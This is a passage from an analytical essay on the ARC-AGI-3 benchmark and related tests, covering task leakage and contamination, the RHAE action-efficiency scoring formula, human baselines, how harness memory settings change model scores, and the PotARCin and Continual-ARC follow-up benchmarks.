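The most obvious danger is that the private tasks leak. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* quotes Lukas Donkers, one of the ARC-AGI-3 designers, who warns that AI companies could train on the private games if they got out. Scores can also reveal information about hidden tasks, even if nobody sees the tasks themselves. Four competitions used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and gave entrants an estimated 10,000 scores. Teams could use each score to check whether their latest change had helped, and so tune their programs to those 100 tasks. In the 2025 competition, entries ran without internet access, and the organisers calculated scores on the final private set only after the competition had closed.

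Preparing on the public tasks can have a similar effect. To make this point, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human moves. Less blatant preparation can also make scores misleading. Researchers at Duke University used three public games to develop a harness, the software that supplies a model with prompts, memory and tools, and it solved all three. On a variant of another game, the harness raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. On yet another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness, a failure that testing on the first three games would not have revealed.

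The hardest problem to control is training on tasks that closely resemble the hidden ones. A developer can ask a model to invent tasks in the benchmark's format, have it solve them, keep the solutions that an automatic checker confirms, and train the model on the reasoning behind them. Repeating this can produce millions of tasks. The hidden tasks remain secret, but the system has practised on so many similar ones that it may hardly need to work anything out. This is a larger version of the lookup table in Chollet's argument. By the developer-aware standard, the hidden tasks are no longer novel, even though the system has never met them.

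Training on many synthetic examples does not guarantee a high score. Vahdati and colleagues report that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of them to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. However, those entries had to run on limited hardware, and a large company can train a much larger model on far more examples. The Foundation keeps systems off its official leaderboard if it knows that developers built them for ARC-AGI-3. But it cannot reliably apply this rule to commercial models, which matter most, because it cannot see their training data.

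There is some direct evidence that ARC material has entered commercial training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model. The prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or any colours, but the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC-AGI's colour code. These pairings of numbers and colours are arbitrary, so the code was almost certainly in the model's training data.

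This doesn't show that Google trained on hidden tasks, or even that it targeted the benchmark. ARC-AGI-1's public tasks had been online for years, so a model could have picked up the code from ordinary web data. In the competition report, Chollet and colleagues say they believe such exposure helps models solve the puzzles, but that they can't measure how much it helps or tell whether it was intentional.

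Some testers also hide the format. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* contains 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch AI will not say which game. This makes it much harder to prepare a system specifically for the test, but readers have to trust Epoch AI that the puzzles measure something worthwhile.

### A check with different private puzzles

A model trained on lookalikes of one benchmark should improve less on a private test with different puzzles than on that benchmark. Guanghan Ning, who maintains a private collection of interactive puzzle games called Witness, made this comparison for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The model set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra has since passed the human baseline, but any model whose developers knew the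 format could have been trained on similar puzzles.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

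Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on genre-specific data. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles without using any of the actual games. But Anthropic has not explained the gain, and Witness cannot show what the training data contained.

ARC Prize instead credits the gain to stronger logical reasoning. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, argued that the Witness results do not rule this out. The puzzle with common mechanics may not have tested novelty, and the poor result in the unusual game could be a one-off. He pointed out that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. This weakens Ning's case, because genre-specific training should have helped most on those games.

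The difference in gains is also hard to interpret because the two benchmarks use different games and scoring scales. ARC-AGI-3 penalises inefficient play heavily, so a model's score can rise quickly from near zero once it begins to understand the games. The same improvement in reasoning might add much less to its score on Witness.

Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though these were much smaller than its gains on ARC-AGI-3. But Witness also consists of interactive puzzle games, so practice on that genre could raise scores on both tests. Genre-specific training seems a plausible part of the explanation, but the evidence does not show that it was the main part, and a company could improve a model's general reasoning and train it on puzzles at the same time. Results for each game from several private collections that differ more widely in kind would help to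 separate the effects of the two.

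## Scoring how efficiently a system learns a new task

A system can complete a game it has never seen without working out the rules, by trying moves until something works. On most levels, ARC-AGI-3 allows random play a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. At those odds, a program that makes 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9999^10,000), and a systematic search does better because it does not repeat attempts. If the score only counted completed levels, a program that succeeded this way would get the same score as a person who understood the level after a dozen moves.

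The top two entries in the 2025 preview competition relied on this kind of search. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and it completed 18 levels for a score of 12.58%. The runner-up built a map of the states it had seen and scored 6.71%.

The benchmark measures action efficiency, which is how few actions a system needs to complete a task the first time it encounters it, compared with the human baseline. The count includes the moves a player makes to learn how a game works and the moves that then win it. Chollet's formula for intelligence divides skill by prior knowledge plus experience, and the action count roughly measures experience. It does not measure prior knowledge, so a system that has practised on similar games may need fewer actions without being better at learning.

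### From action counts to a score

ARC Prize calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). It draws on a measure from robot navigation that gives a robot more credit for reaching its destination by a shorter path. Let h be the human baseline for a level and a the number of actions the system took. Then

level score = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²) if the system completes the level, and 0 if it does not

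Each level's number is its weight, so level 4 counts four times as much as level 1. If W is the total weight of all the levels in a game and C is the total for the levels the system completed, then

game score = min(C ÷ W, sum of [weight × level score] ÷ W)

The benchmark score is the average of the game scores.

Because the ratio is squared, a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level instead of 50%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The Foundation thought an unsquared ratio would give too much credit to wasteful play. Later levels count more because a player might complete the first by luck, while the last ones require most of what the player has learned from the game.

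The limit of 1.15 stops a single level from dominating the result. Without it, a two-action shortcut through a level that takes people 20 actions would score 100, because the ratio of 10 is squared. A system reaches the limit when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer does not raise its score. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%. ARC Prize's scoring documentation agrees with the text, and so does *VISTA* (2026), a study of a visual harness that used the official scorer.

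The other limit, C ÷ W, prevents a system from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very fast. In a five-level game, completing the first four earns at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

Testing one model can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the Foundation stops a run that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible because a level that took that many actions would earn 4% at most. But players have to complete the levels in order. If stopping ends the whole game, as the paper's wording suggests, a system that is slow to understand level 2 cannot attempt the later levels, where it might have played well.

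### A worked example

Suppose a system plays a game with five levels, as in the illustrations in *ARC-AGI-3*. The published games have six to ten levels.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
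| Total: 15 | | | | 5.5 |

The game score is 5.5/15 = 36.7%, well under the 66.7% limit for completing four levels. Without squaring, the score would be 7/15 = 46.7%. A count of completed levels would give the same system 80%.

Of the 63.3 points the system lost, 33.3 came from the unfinished last level and 30 from taking twice as many actions as people on levels 2 and 4. A system that completed all five levels but took 1.65 times the baseline number of actions on each would also score 36.7%. Readers need the score for each level to tell whether a system could not solve a level or solved them all slowly.

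### The people behind the baseline

For each level, the Foundation ranks the first-time players who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses the median number as the baseline. If the number of players is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts, so the third-lowest count is the baseline whether four or five players completed the level.

The rule was stricter when the benchmark launched in March 2026. The second-best player set the baseline, and a level score could not exceed 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the Foundation changed both parts in April. In at least one level, players had to make a choice before they could know which route was shortest, so one lucky run could set a baseline that equally able players could not reach. Players who easily beat the baseline on every level except one also scored below 100%, because their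 other levels could not offset the weak one. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI, and the new rule was still in the documentation in November 2026.

Half a percentage point is a large difference on this benchmark, because the leading models scored less than that at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives launch scores of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.25% for Opus 4.6. In the April revision of the paper, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%. The rule change may have reversed the order, but it is unlikely to be the only cause of the differences, because GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20% even though the new rule should only have made the baselines easier.

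An ordinary person would probably not reach the baseline, although calling it 100% can suggest otherwise. In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the official logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the baseline was demanding, but the completion figures also suggest that it was. They conflict with Alberto's claim, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that people reliably score above 90%.

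The average is low because the baseline leaves out anyone who failed the level. For example, 14 people tried the public game bp35 and only two finished, so the slower of those two set the baseline for the last level. The baseline represents competent play on each level, and no single person has to meet it throughout a game.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, compares the method to p-hacking, or choosing an analysis for the result it gives. The complaint is that the rules guarantee a high human score, punish any performance below it and hide any performance above it, so the result is close to a yes-or-no verdict on whether a system matches people. That overstates the effect of squaring, since a system that takes 1.4 times the baseline still gets about half the credit. But the complaint does identify a misleading comparison in the launch publicity. "Humans can solve 100%" meant that at least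 two people had completed each game, while the models' "below 1%" was an efficiency score.

The choice of baseline affects every score. If every baseline in the worked example were 20% lower, each level score would fall to 0.8² = 0.64 of its value, and the game score would drop from 36.7% to 23.5% even though the system had played the same moves. Two systems would usually stay in the same order, but a claim that one of them plays at human level might no longer hold.

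The problem is greater when nobody has tested people systematically. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies the same kind of score to AGI Maze, a benchmark with 106 targets, and sets the baseline at 70% of the benchmark's step limit. This figure was chosen after looking at the AGI Maze team's own playthroughs, and the paper states that it is not a calibrated human baseline. Using the full step limit instead would roughly double every score not already at its maximum.

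### What an action count leaves out

A player who knows nothing about a game has to experiment, and the score counts those experiments. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that squaring penalises unguided exploration especially heavily. If the baseline is 20 actions and a system makes ten extra moves to check how a lever works, it scores 44% for the level. But the people who set the baseline also had to explore, so a system loses no points by exploring as much as they did. The Foundation separately estimates how few actions a player would need after mastering the game, but does not use that estimate as the baseline.

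The score still cannot distinguish wasteful exploration from caution. It also may not show how efficient a system could be if it tried to use fewer actions. OpenAI notes that the models do not know how ARC Prize will score them and are told only that the goal is to win. The human testers earned a bonus for each game they solved, regardless of speed, so the comparison does not seem unfair to either side. Both the models and the humans might have used fewer actions if asked.

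Reasoning steps, calls to software tools and internal retries do not count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes before a move without lowering its score. People had about 20 minutes for a game, with a hard limit of 30. A model that can run code can build a simulation of the game, try thousands of plans in it and carry out only the best one. The formula therefore discourages blind search in the game but not in the simulation. Most of this seems reasonable for a test of learning, because the simulation only helps if the system has worked out the rules correctly, but the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

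The score also leaves out cost, which ARC Prize publishes beside it. GPT-6 Astra's run with ARC Prize's basic harness cost $26,098 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human attempt at $12.78 before bonuses. Most of that $12.78 pays for the person's time and willingness to take part; the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Someone choosing between a system and a human worker would need to compare the $475 with the $12.78, but neither that comparison nor one with the brain's electricity shows which of them learned from less experience.

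The efficiency part of the score may also add little for the strongest models. The ARC Prize Foundation had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even in games it could complete, but it reports that a frontier model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person. If so, most of the difference between two such models would come from how many levels they complete, and the efficiency part would mainly prevent models from scoring well by brute force.

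### How much the harness changes the score

A change of harness can affect a score more than a change of model.

The Duke harness let Claude Opus 4.6 write Python code to search and process the record of its past moves. Each picture in a game has 4,096 cells, so a complete record soon becomes too long for a model to read at once. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. The Foundation concluded that the model could perceive the games well enough, since it succeeded through the same interface when it had the right strategy. It also concluded that gains from a specially engineered harness do not carry over to unseen games. The contrast between these two games is weaker evidence for the second conclusion than it looks, because people also found bp35 harder. It had the lowest human completion rate of the 25 public games, while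 half of the 12 people who tried tr87 completed it.

OpenAI's experiment changed only how the harness handled memory. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. That limit leaves room for at most 42 complete pictures, but a single late level can take 50 moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, a step it calls compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output text.

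Both of those figures come from the public games. On the semi-private games, the same model had scored 7.8% with ARC Prize's harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored on the official leaderboard, which uses the semi-private games. These scores are not comparable because they come from different sets of games. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the new settings fell in the same proportion from the public to the semi-private games as its official score did, it would be about 22%, lower than Opus 5's. Nobody has shown that it would fall in that proportion, but the public result is not enough to show that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5.

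ARC Prize now tests with two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps the visible history, including any notes the model writes for itself, but discards its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features supplied by the model's developer, such as retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort.

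| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (to the nearest $100) | Provider Adapter cost (to the nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
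| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The widely quoted 62.7% and 99.9% are the best scores for each harness and come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly affected the score. More reasoning did not cost more overall. The most expensive run used the Standard harness with no reasoning effort, and the cheapest used the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. A likely reason is that a model that learns how a game works sooner makes fewer calls before it finishes.

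Neither company's figures separate the effect of keeping the reasoning from that of summarising the history. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tried to separate them by testing Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, on four games. The Standard harness scored 63 points lower than the Provider Adapter. Summarising old moves instead of dropping them closed 86% of this gap, even though the harness still discarded the model's reasoning. That version kept the Standard harness's instruction inviting the model to note anything worth remembering. Without the instruction, summaries closed only 43% of the gap, and replaying the model's reasoning closed the rest. So a model can apparently compensate for lost reasoning with good notes, if it is prompted to take them. The exact percentages are unreliable because each version was run only once per game.

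A controlled experiment by Lencevicius gives firmer evidence on why memory matters. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, was given a fact early in a task and later had to choose it from ten options. With the full history, it was right in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped older messages, it was still right every time if it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 episodes if it could not, which is close to chance. A small Anthropic model showed the same pattern. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a model that forgets what a button does can press it again, but each repeated test adds to its action count, so a weak memory can look like slow learning.

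Even a description of a harness may not show what the model saw. Entries in the benchmark's Kaggle competition must run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. ARC Prize (2026) gave the competition's first milestone prize to the Duck, a harness in which a small open-source model plays by writing and running Python. Lencevicius notes that the Duck is meant to keep the model's reasoning from turn to turn, but that one competitor's audit found the reasoning never reached the prompt in the standard code.

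### Which setup measures the model

The ARC Prize Foundation originally held that official scores should involve no special harness. It wanted to measure how well a model handles an unfamiliar task, not the human ingenuity used to prepare the model for it. The Standard harness supplies everything a player needs to solve the games and leaves the choice of what to write down to the model. Every company's model gets the same simple interface, and the Foundation believes that a future AGI should succeed under these conditions.

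OpenAI replied that a generic harness is also a choice and can put some models at a disadvantage. It trains its models to keep their reasoning during a long task and runs them that way in its products, so a test that deletes the reasoning after each move puts them in a situation their users would rarely encounter. The Decoder reports that the two sides disagreed about whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, using the same harness did not give the models the same conditions.

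Chollet accepted part of this argument. According to The Decoder, he rules out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. Companies may then use different settings, which he called "a potential parity issue", but he finds this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize has since said it will publish both results and label them. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%.

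Chollet's distinction seems right, and the comparison with people supports allowing retained reasoning. A person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. With the Standard harness, a model is more like someone who loses her train of thought after every move and has to rely on her notes. Testing how well a model copes with that is still useful, and the Standard harness remains the better choice for comparing models from different companies. But Astra's 62.7% does not measure how well it learns when its memory works normally. The 99.9% describes the model together with OpenAI's memory features, so a customer can learn little from it about a product that lacks them.

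One way to check whether a harness is general is to try it on games its designers have not seen. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) applies this check to harnesses that a model writes for itself. The model receives feedback from five games and can revise its harness twice. The researchers then compare its improvement on those games with its improvement on others. The Provider Adapter passes a version of this check, since Astra's large gain came on the semi-private games. The gain is therefore unlikely to have come from tuning the harness to particular games, though this result doesn't rule out that OpenAI trained the model on similar ones.

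### Scores from March to November 2026

The early scores below come from The Decoder's launch report and the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by ddxgz, gives the results for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and Alberto gives the result for Opus 4.8. Most of the later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026 and lists one score per entry without naming the harness.

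| Date | Model | Harness | Task set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official | Semi-private | 0.37% at launch, 0.40% in April revision |
| March | GPT-5.4 | Official | Semi-private | 0.26% at launch, 0.20% in April revision |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | Semi-private | 0.25% at launch, 0.50% in April revision |
| March | Grok-4.20 | Official | Semi-private | 0.00% at launch, 0.10% in April revision |
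| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | Official | Semi-private | 0.18% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Official | Semi-private | 0.43% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | Official | Semi-private | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.2% |
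| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Not named | Not named | 72.4% |
| September | GPT-6.1 Sol | Not named | Not named | 96.4% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not named | Not named | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not named | Not named | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not named | Not named | 99.1% |
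| November | GPT-6.2 | Not named | Not named | 100.0% |

The list gives 99.95% for GPT-6, which matches Astra's result on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter, so the unnamed harness for the other recent leaders is probably the Provider Adapter too. If so, the rise from 0.5% to 100% overstates how much the models improved, because the harness also changed. With ARC Prize's simpler harness throughout, the rise was still very large, from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September.

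Even that harness may have changed slightly. The prompt printed in the April paper stated that the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The September version, which Lencevicius used, has a line inviting the model to include anything it wants to remember, and his experiment suggests that this line can affect scores. The change is very unlikely to explain most of the rise, but small differences between early and late scores are not safe to interpret.

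Some recent models still do poorly on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September. ARC-AGI-3 therefore still separates models that look similar on the older grid puzzles, although it is now almost useless for ranking the leaders. Without the name of the harness, readers cannot tell how much of a low score comes from the model and how much from poor memory features in the harness.

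### What a full score leaves open

*ARC-AGI-3* defined success in advance as matching human action efficiency, averaged over all the private games, when a system plays each game for the first time. Astra reached that efficiency on the semi-private games. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it beat the baseline on 96% of levels and, on average, needed slightly under half as many actions. The result does not cover the 55 fully private games.

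A system can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, because a level can earn up to 115% and make up for a worse one. In a five-level game, a system that earned the maximum on levels 2 to 5 would get 100% even if it took five times as many actions as the baseline on level 1. ARC Prize has described a score of 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level of every game, but the current formula does not require that. The score is also capped at 100%, so it cannot show whether GPT-6.2 learns faster than Astra. *VISTA* also reports total actions, which separates runs that have the same score.

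Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said at the launch that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. When scores did improve rapidly, ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It said that the benchmark, with its narrow scope and fixed format, does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal.

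These two statements are consistent, since real progress can fall short of the goal. The second also matches ARC Prize's account that it made clear from the start that saturating the benchmark would not prove a system was AGI. But that statement does limit the claim that the benchmark measures the gap between AI and human learning. The gap has closed on these games, by this measure and with this kind of harness. ARC-AGI-3 scores can't show whether it has also closed on tasks where the feedback is noisy or the goal keeps changing.

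ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* already refers to ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation, but the results list of 20 November has no scores for it. The present formula would be hard to reuse for open-ended tasks because it needs a definite end point and a count of the actions people took to reach it, and such tasks may have neither.

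## Checking whether a learned rule carries over

A system can solve a new task with a different rule from the one the tester intended, just as a CoinRun agent can reach the coin by always going right. To find out which rule the system used, the tester has to ask another question about the same task.

### One correct answer, two rules

Suppose a task's intended rule is to reverse a row of numbers, and it gives two examples: 5 0 7 becomes 7 0 5, and 1 2 3 becomes 3 2 1. The test item is 4 9 6, and the system answers 6 9 4. A system that only swaps the first and last numbers would give the same answer, because the middle number stays in place under both rules. A follow-up item with four numbers distinguishes the two rules. Given 1 3 5 7, a system that reverses the row answers 7 5 3 1, and one that swaps the ends answers 7 3 5 1.

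So far the follow-up only shows which rule the system used. The tester cannot mark 7 3 5 1 as wrong, because the two examples fit both rules equally well. If she adds a third example in which 2 8 6 4 becomes 4 6 8 2, only reversal fits all three. A system that overlooked this example would still pass the original test item, but it would fail the follow-up.

The same problem occurs in real puzzles. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) discusses an ARC-AGI-1 task with grids of three rows and three columns. Each row has one grey cell, and its position determines the row's new colour. One program for generating more examples keeps the grids at that size. Another makes them wider, divides each row into three regions and chooses the colour by region. Both programs fit the original examples, but a solver would have little reason to infer the wider version. When Beger and colleagues checked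 models' rules against examples from the broader generators, accuracy fell to about 3%. This result is little evidence about the models' abilities, because the original examples did not determine the answers to the follow-ups.

### Using one rule in five ways

PotARCin, which the Santa Fe Institute team published in September 2026, tests whether a model can use the rule of an ARC task for more than producing one output grid. It adds five types of question to each of the 400 public training tasks in ARC-AGI-1.

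| Type | What the model has to do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a Python program that carries out the rule | The program works on the task's own examples, about 250 stored ones and 50 newly generated ones |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule | All five judgements are right |
| Constrained generation | Invent a new pair that follows the rule | A reference program turns the invented input into the invented output |
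| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks the rule | The repaired pair follows the rule, and neither grid has changed in more than 70% of its cells |
| Inversion | Find an input that would produce a given output | The reference program turns that input into the given output |

The team tested five models, all at low reasoning effort. They also wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC, which none of the models could have seen.

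| Model | ARC-AGI-1: original question | ARC-AGI-1: all five types | P-ARC: original question | P-ARC: all five types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

On ARC-AGI-1, scores fall by 25 to 52 percentage points from the original question to the stricter measure, which covers all five types. The ranking of the models also changes, with Kimi moving from last place to third. Gemini and Claude are almost level on the original question but 20.6 points apart on the stricter measure.

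The drop is a poor measure of how much worse a model gets when the question changes, because much of it comes from requiring five passes instead of one. A model that passed each type 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time if its failures were independent. The models did better than they would have if their failures were independent, because a task that is easy in one form tends to be easy in the others. Even so, Kimi passed all five types on only 38.6% of the tasks, although it scored at least as well on each type as on the original question.

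As a control, Beger and colleagues tested whether asking varied questions exposes more failures than repeating one type, using 20 tasks where GPT-5.4 had passed all five types of question. At least one failure appeared in 25.5% of trials when they asked each of the five types once, and in 20.2% when they asked one type five times. The difference was small, and it nearly disappeared (15.0% against 14.4%) when they left out constrained generation. Most of the failures in this experiment seem to reflect unreliability that repeating a single type of question would also have found.

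A further analysis compared the models' programs with their other answers. When a model had written a correct program but got another question wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer in only 21.1% of cases on ARC-AGI-1. The team treats this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly, but a correct program will almost always disagree with a wrong answer, so a low percentage is almost inevitable. How often the wrong answers occurred is more informative. In the published counts, models whose program worked on the task's own examples and test item still failed 16% of constrained generation questions and 10% of inversions, and misjudged 7% of the individual pairs in classification.

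Even those errors don't show that a model had the right rule and failed to apply it. Each question came in a new conversation, so the model could not see its program and had to infer the rule again from the examples. It may have inferred a different rule the second time.

The results don't show that the models reuse rules less reliably than people do, because there is no human baseline for the five types. Before accepting a P-ARC task, the team checked only that at least one colleague other than its author could answer the original question. People might also get one of five questions wrong, and many could not write the program at all.

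The low P-ARC scores suggest that unfamiliar tasks make the problem much worse, although the models also did far worse there on the original question. More reasoning would probably help, since Claude's score for all five types on ARC-AGI-1 was 37.6% with a thinking budget and 21.8% without one. All five models are older than the ones that now lead ARC-AGI-3. P-ARC is now public, so its tasks may not stay novel for long.

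### Coming back to a task later

PotARCin gives a model the examples again with every question. A system that works for weeks should not need them each time, and its experience should ideally help with new tasks too. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, measure both effects. The benchmark, published in November, works like this:

1. The system receives a stream of 200 puzzles from 25 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Each task comes up eight times, always with a new input, and up to 141 puzzles can pass before it returns. A label identifies the task.
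2. For each puzzle, the system can submit an answer or request an example. It learns only whether an answer is right or wrong. Each wrong answer or example costs one point, with at most eight of each, and failing the puzzle costs the full budget of 16.
3. Between puzzles, the system may keep anything it likes, including notes, programs or changes to its weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.
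4. The researchers then freeze the system and give it 100 new inputs from the 25 familiar tasks and 100 tasks that were not in the stream. Nothing it learns from one test puzzle reaches the next.

They compare its costs with those of the same system when they wipe its memory before every puzzle:

saving = (budget used with memory wiped − budget used with memory kept) ÷ budget used with memory wiped

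If a system uses 40% of its budget without memory and 10% with it, the saving is 75%.

Remembering answers doesn't help on either test because the inputs are new. Remembering rules reduces the feedback a system needs on familiar tasks but not on unseen ones. Getting better at working out rules should reduce it on both. Lenton and colleagues call the reduction on familiar tasks memorisation, though it also requires some generalisation, since the system has to apply what it remembers to a new grid.

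The unseen tasks come from a public set, so the model may have encountered them in its original training. The version without memory had the same original training, so the saving still shows what the stream added.

Most of the experiments used two language models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash.

| What the system kept | Saving on familiar tasks | Saving on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
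| Only the examples it had paid for | Qwen 37%, GLM 44% | None |
| Notes, with the harness's usual instructions | Qwen none, GLM 25% | None measurable |
| One program per task, which a fixed procedure stored and reran | Qwen 65%, GLM 81% | Qwen 3%, GLM 5%, neither clearly above zero |
| Notes and programs that GLM wrote for Qwen, with expert instructions for both | Qwen 34% | None measurable |
| New weights, after training Qwen to imitate GLM | Qwen 57% | Qwen 29% |

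Saved programs worked best on familiar tasks, but a program for one task rarely solves another. Notes did worse than keeping the examples, partly because of the harness. GLM had written down a rule for every task, but the harness displayed only six entries at a time and chose them before the next task was known. GLM saw the relevant rule on only 40 of 154 returns to a task. When the researchers told GLM to write, check and reuse a program for each task, its saving on familiar tasks rose to 74%. A tester who saw only the poor result with ordinary notes might have concluded that GLM had not learned the rules, when often the harness had not shown them to it again.

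Only training produced a clear saving on unseen tasks. Some of that saving came from Qwen learning to use the harness. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unseen tasks in the harness, but 31 in a simpler setup without tools. With expert instructions in the harness, it solved between 22 and 33. After training, it solved 47 to 52, so it had also learned something that helped with the puzzles themselves. The saving on unseen tasks rose to 40% with a stream of 50 tasks instead of 25, and was 39% with 100.

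This doesn't show that a system can get better at new tasks simply by updating its weights as it works. Qwen learned from a stronger model that had read expert instructions, and the methods Lenton and colleagues tried without a teacher did not work. The unseen tasks also share many basic operations with the familiar ones, such as filling cells and moving objects. The main comparisons used one fixed stream and mostly small models, and the error margins do not include variation between training runs. The gain on unseen tasks is still good evidence that experience can carry over to rules a system did not practise, at least among puzzles of the same kind.

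### Winning with the wrong theory

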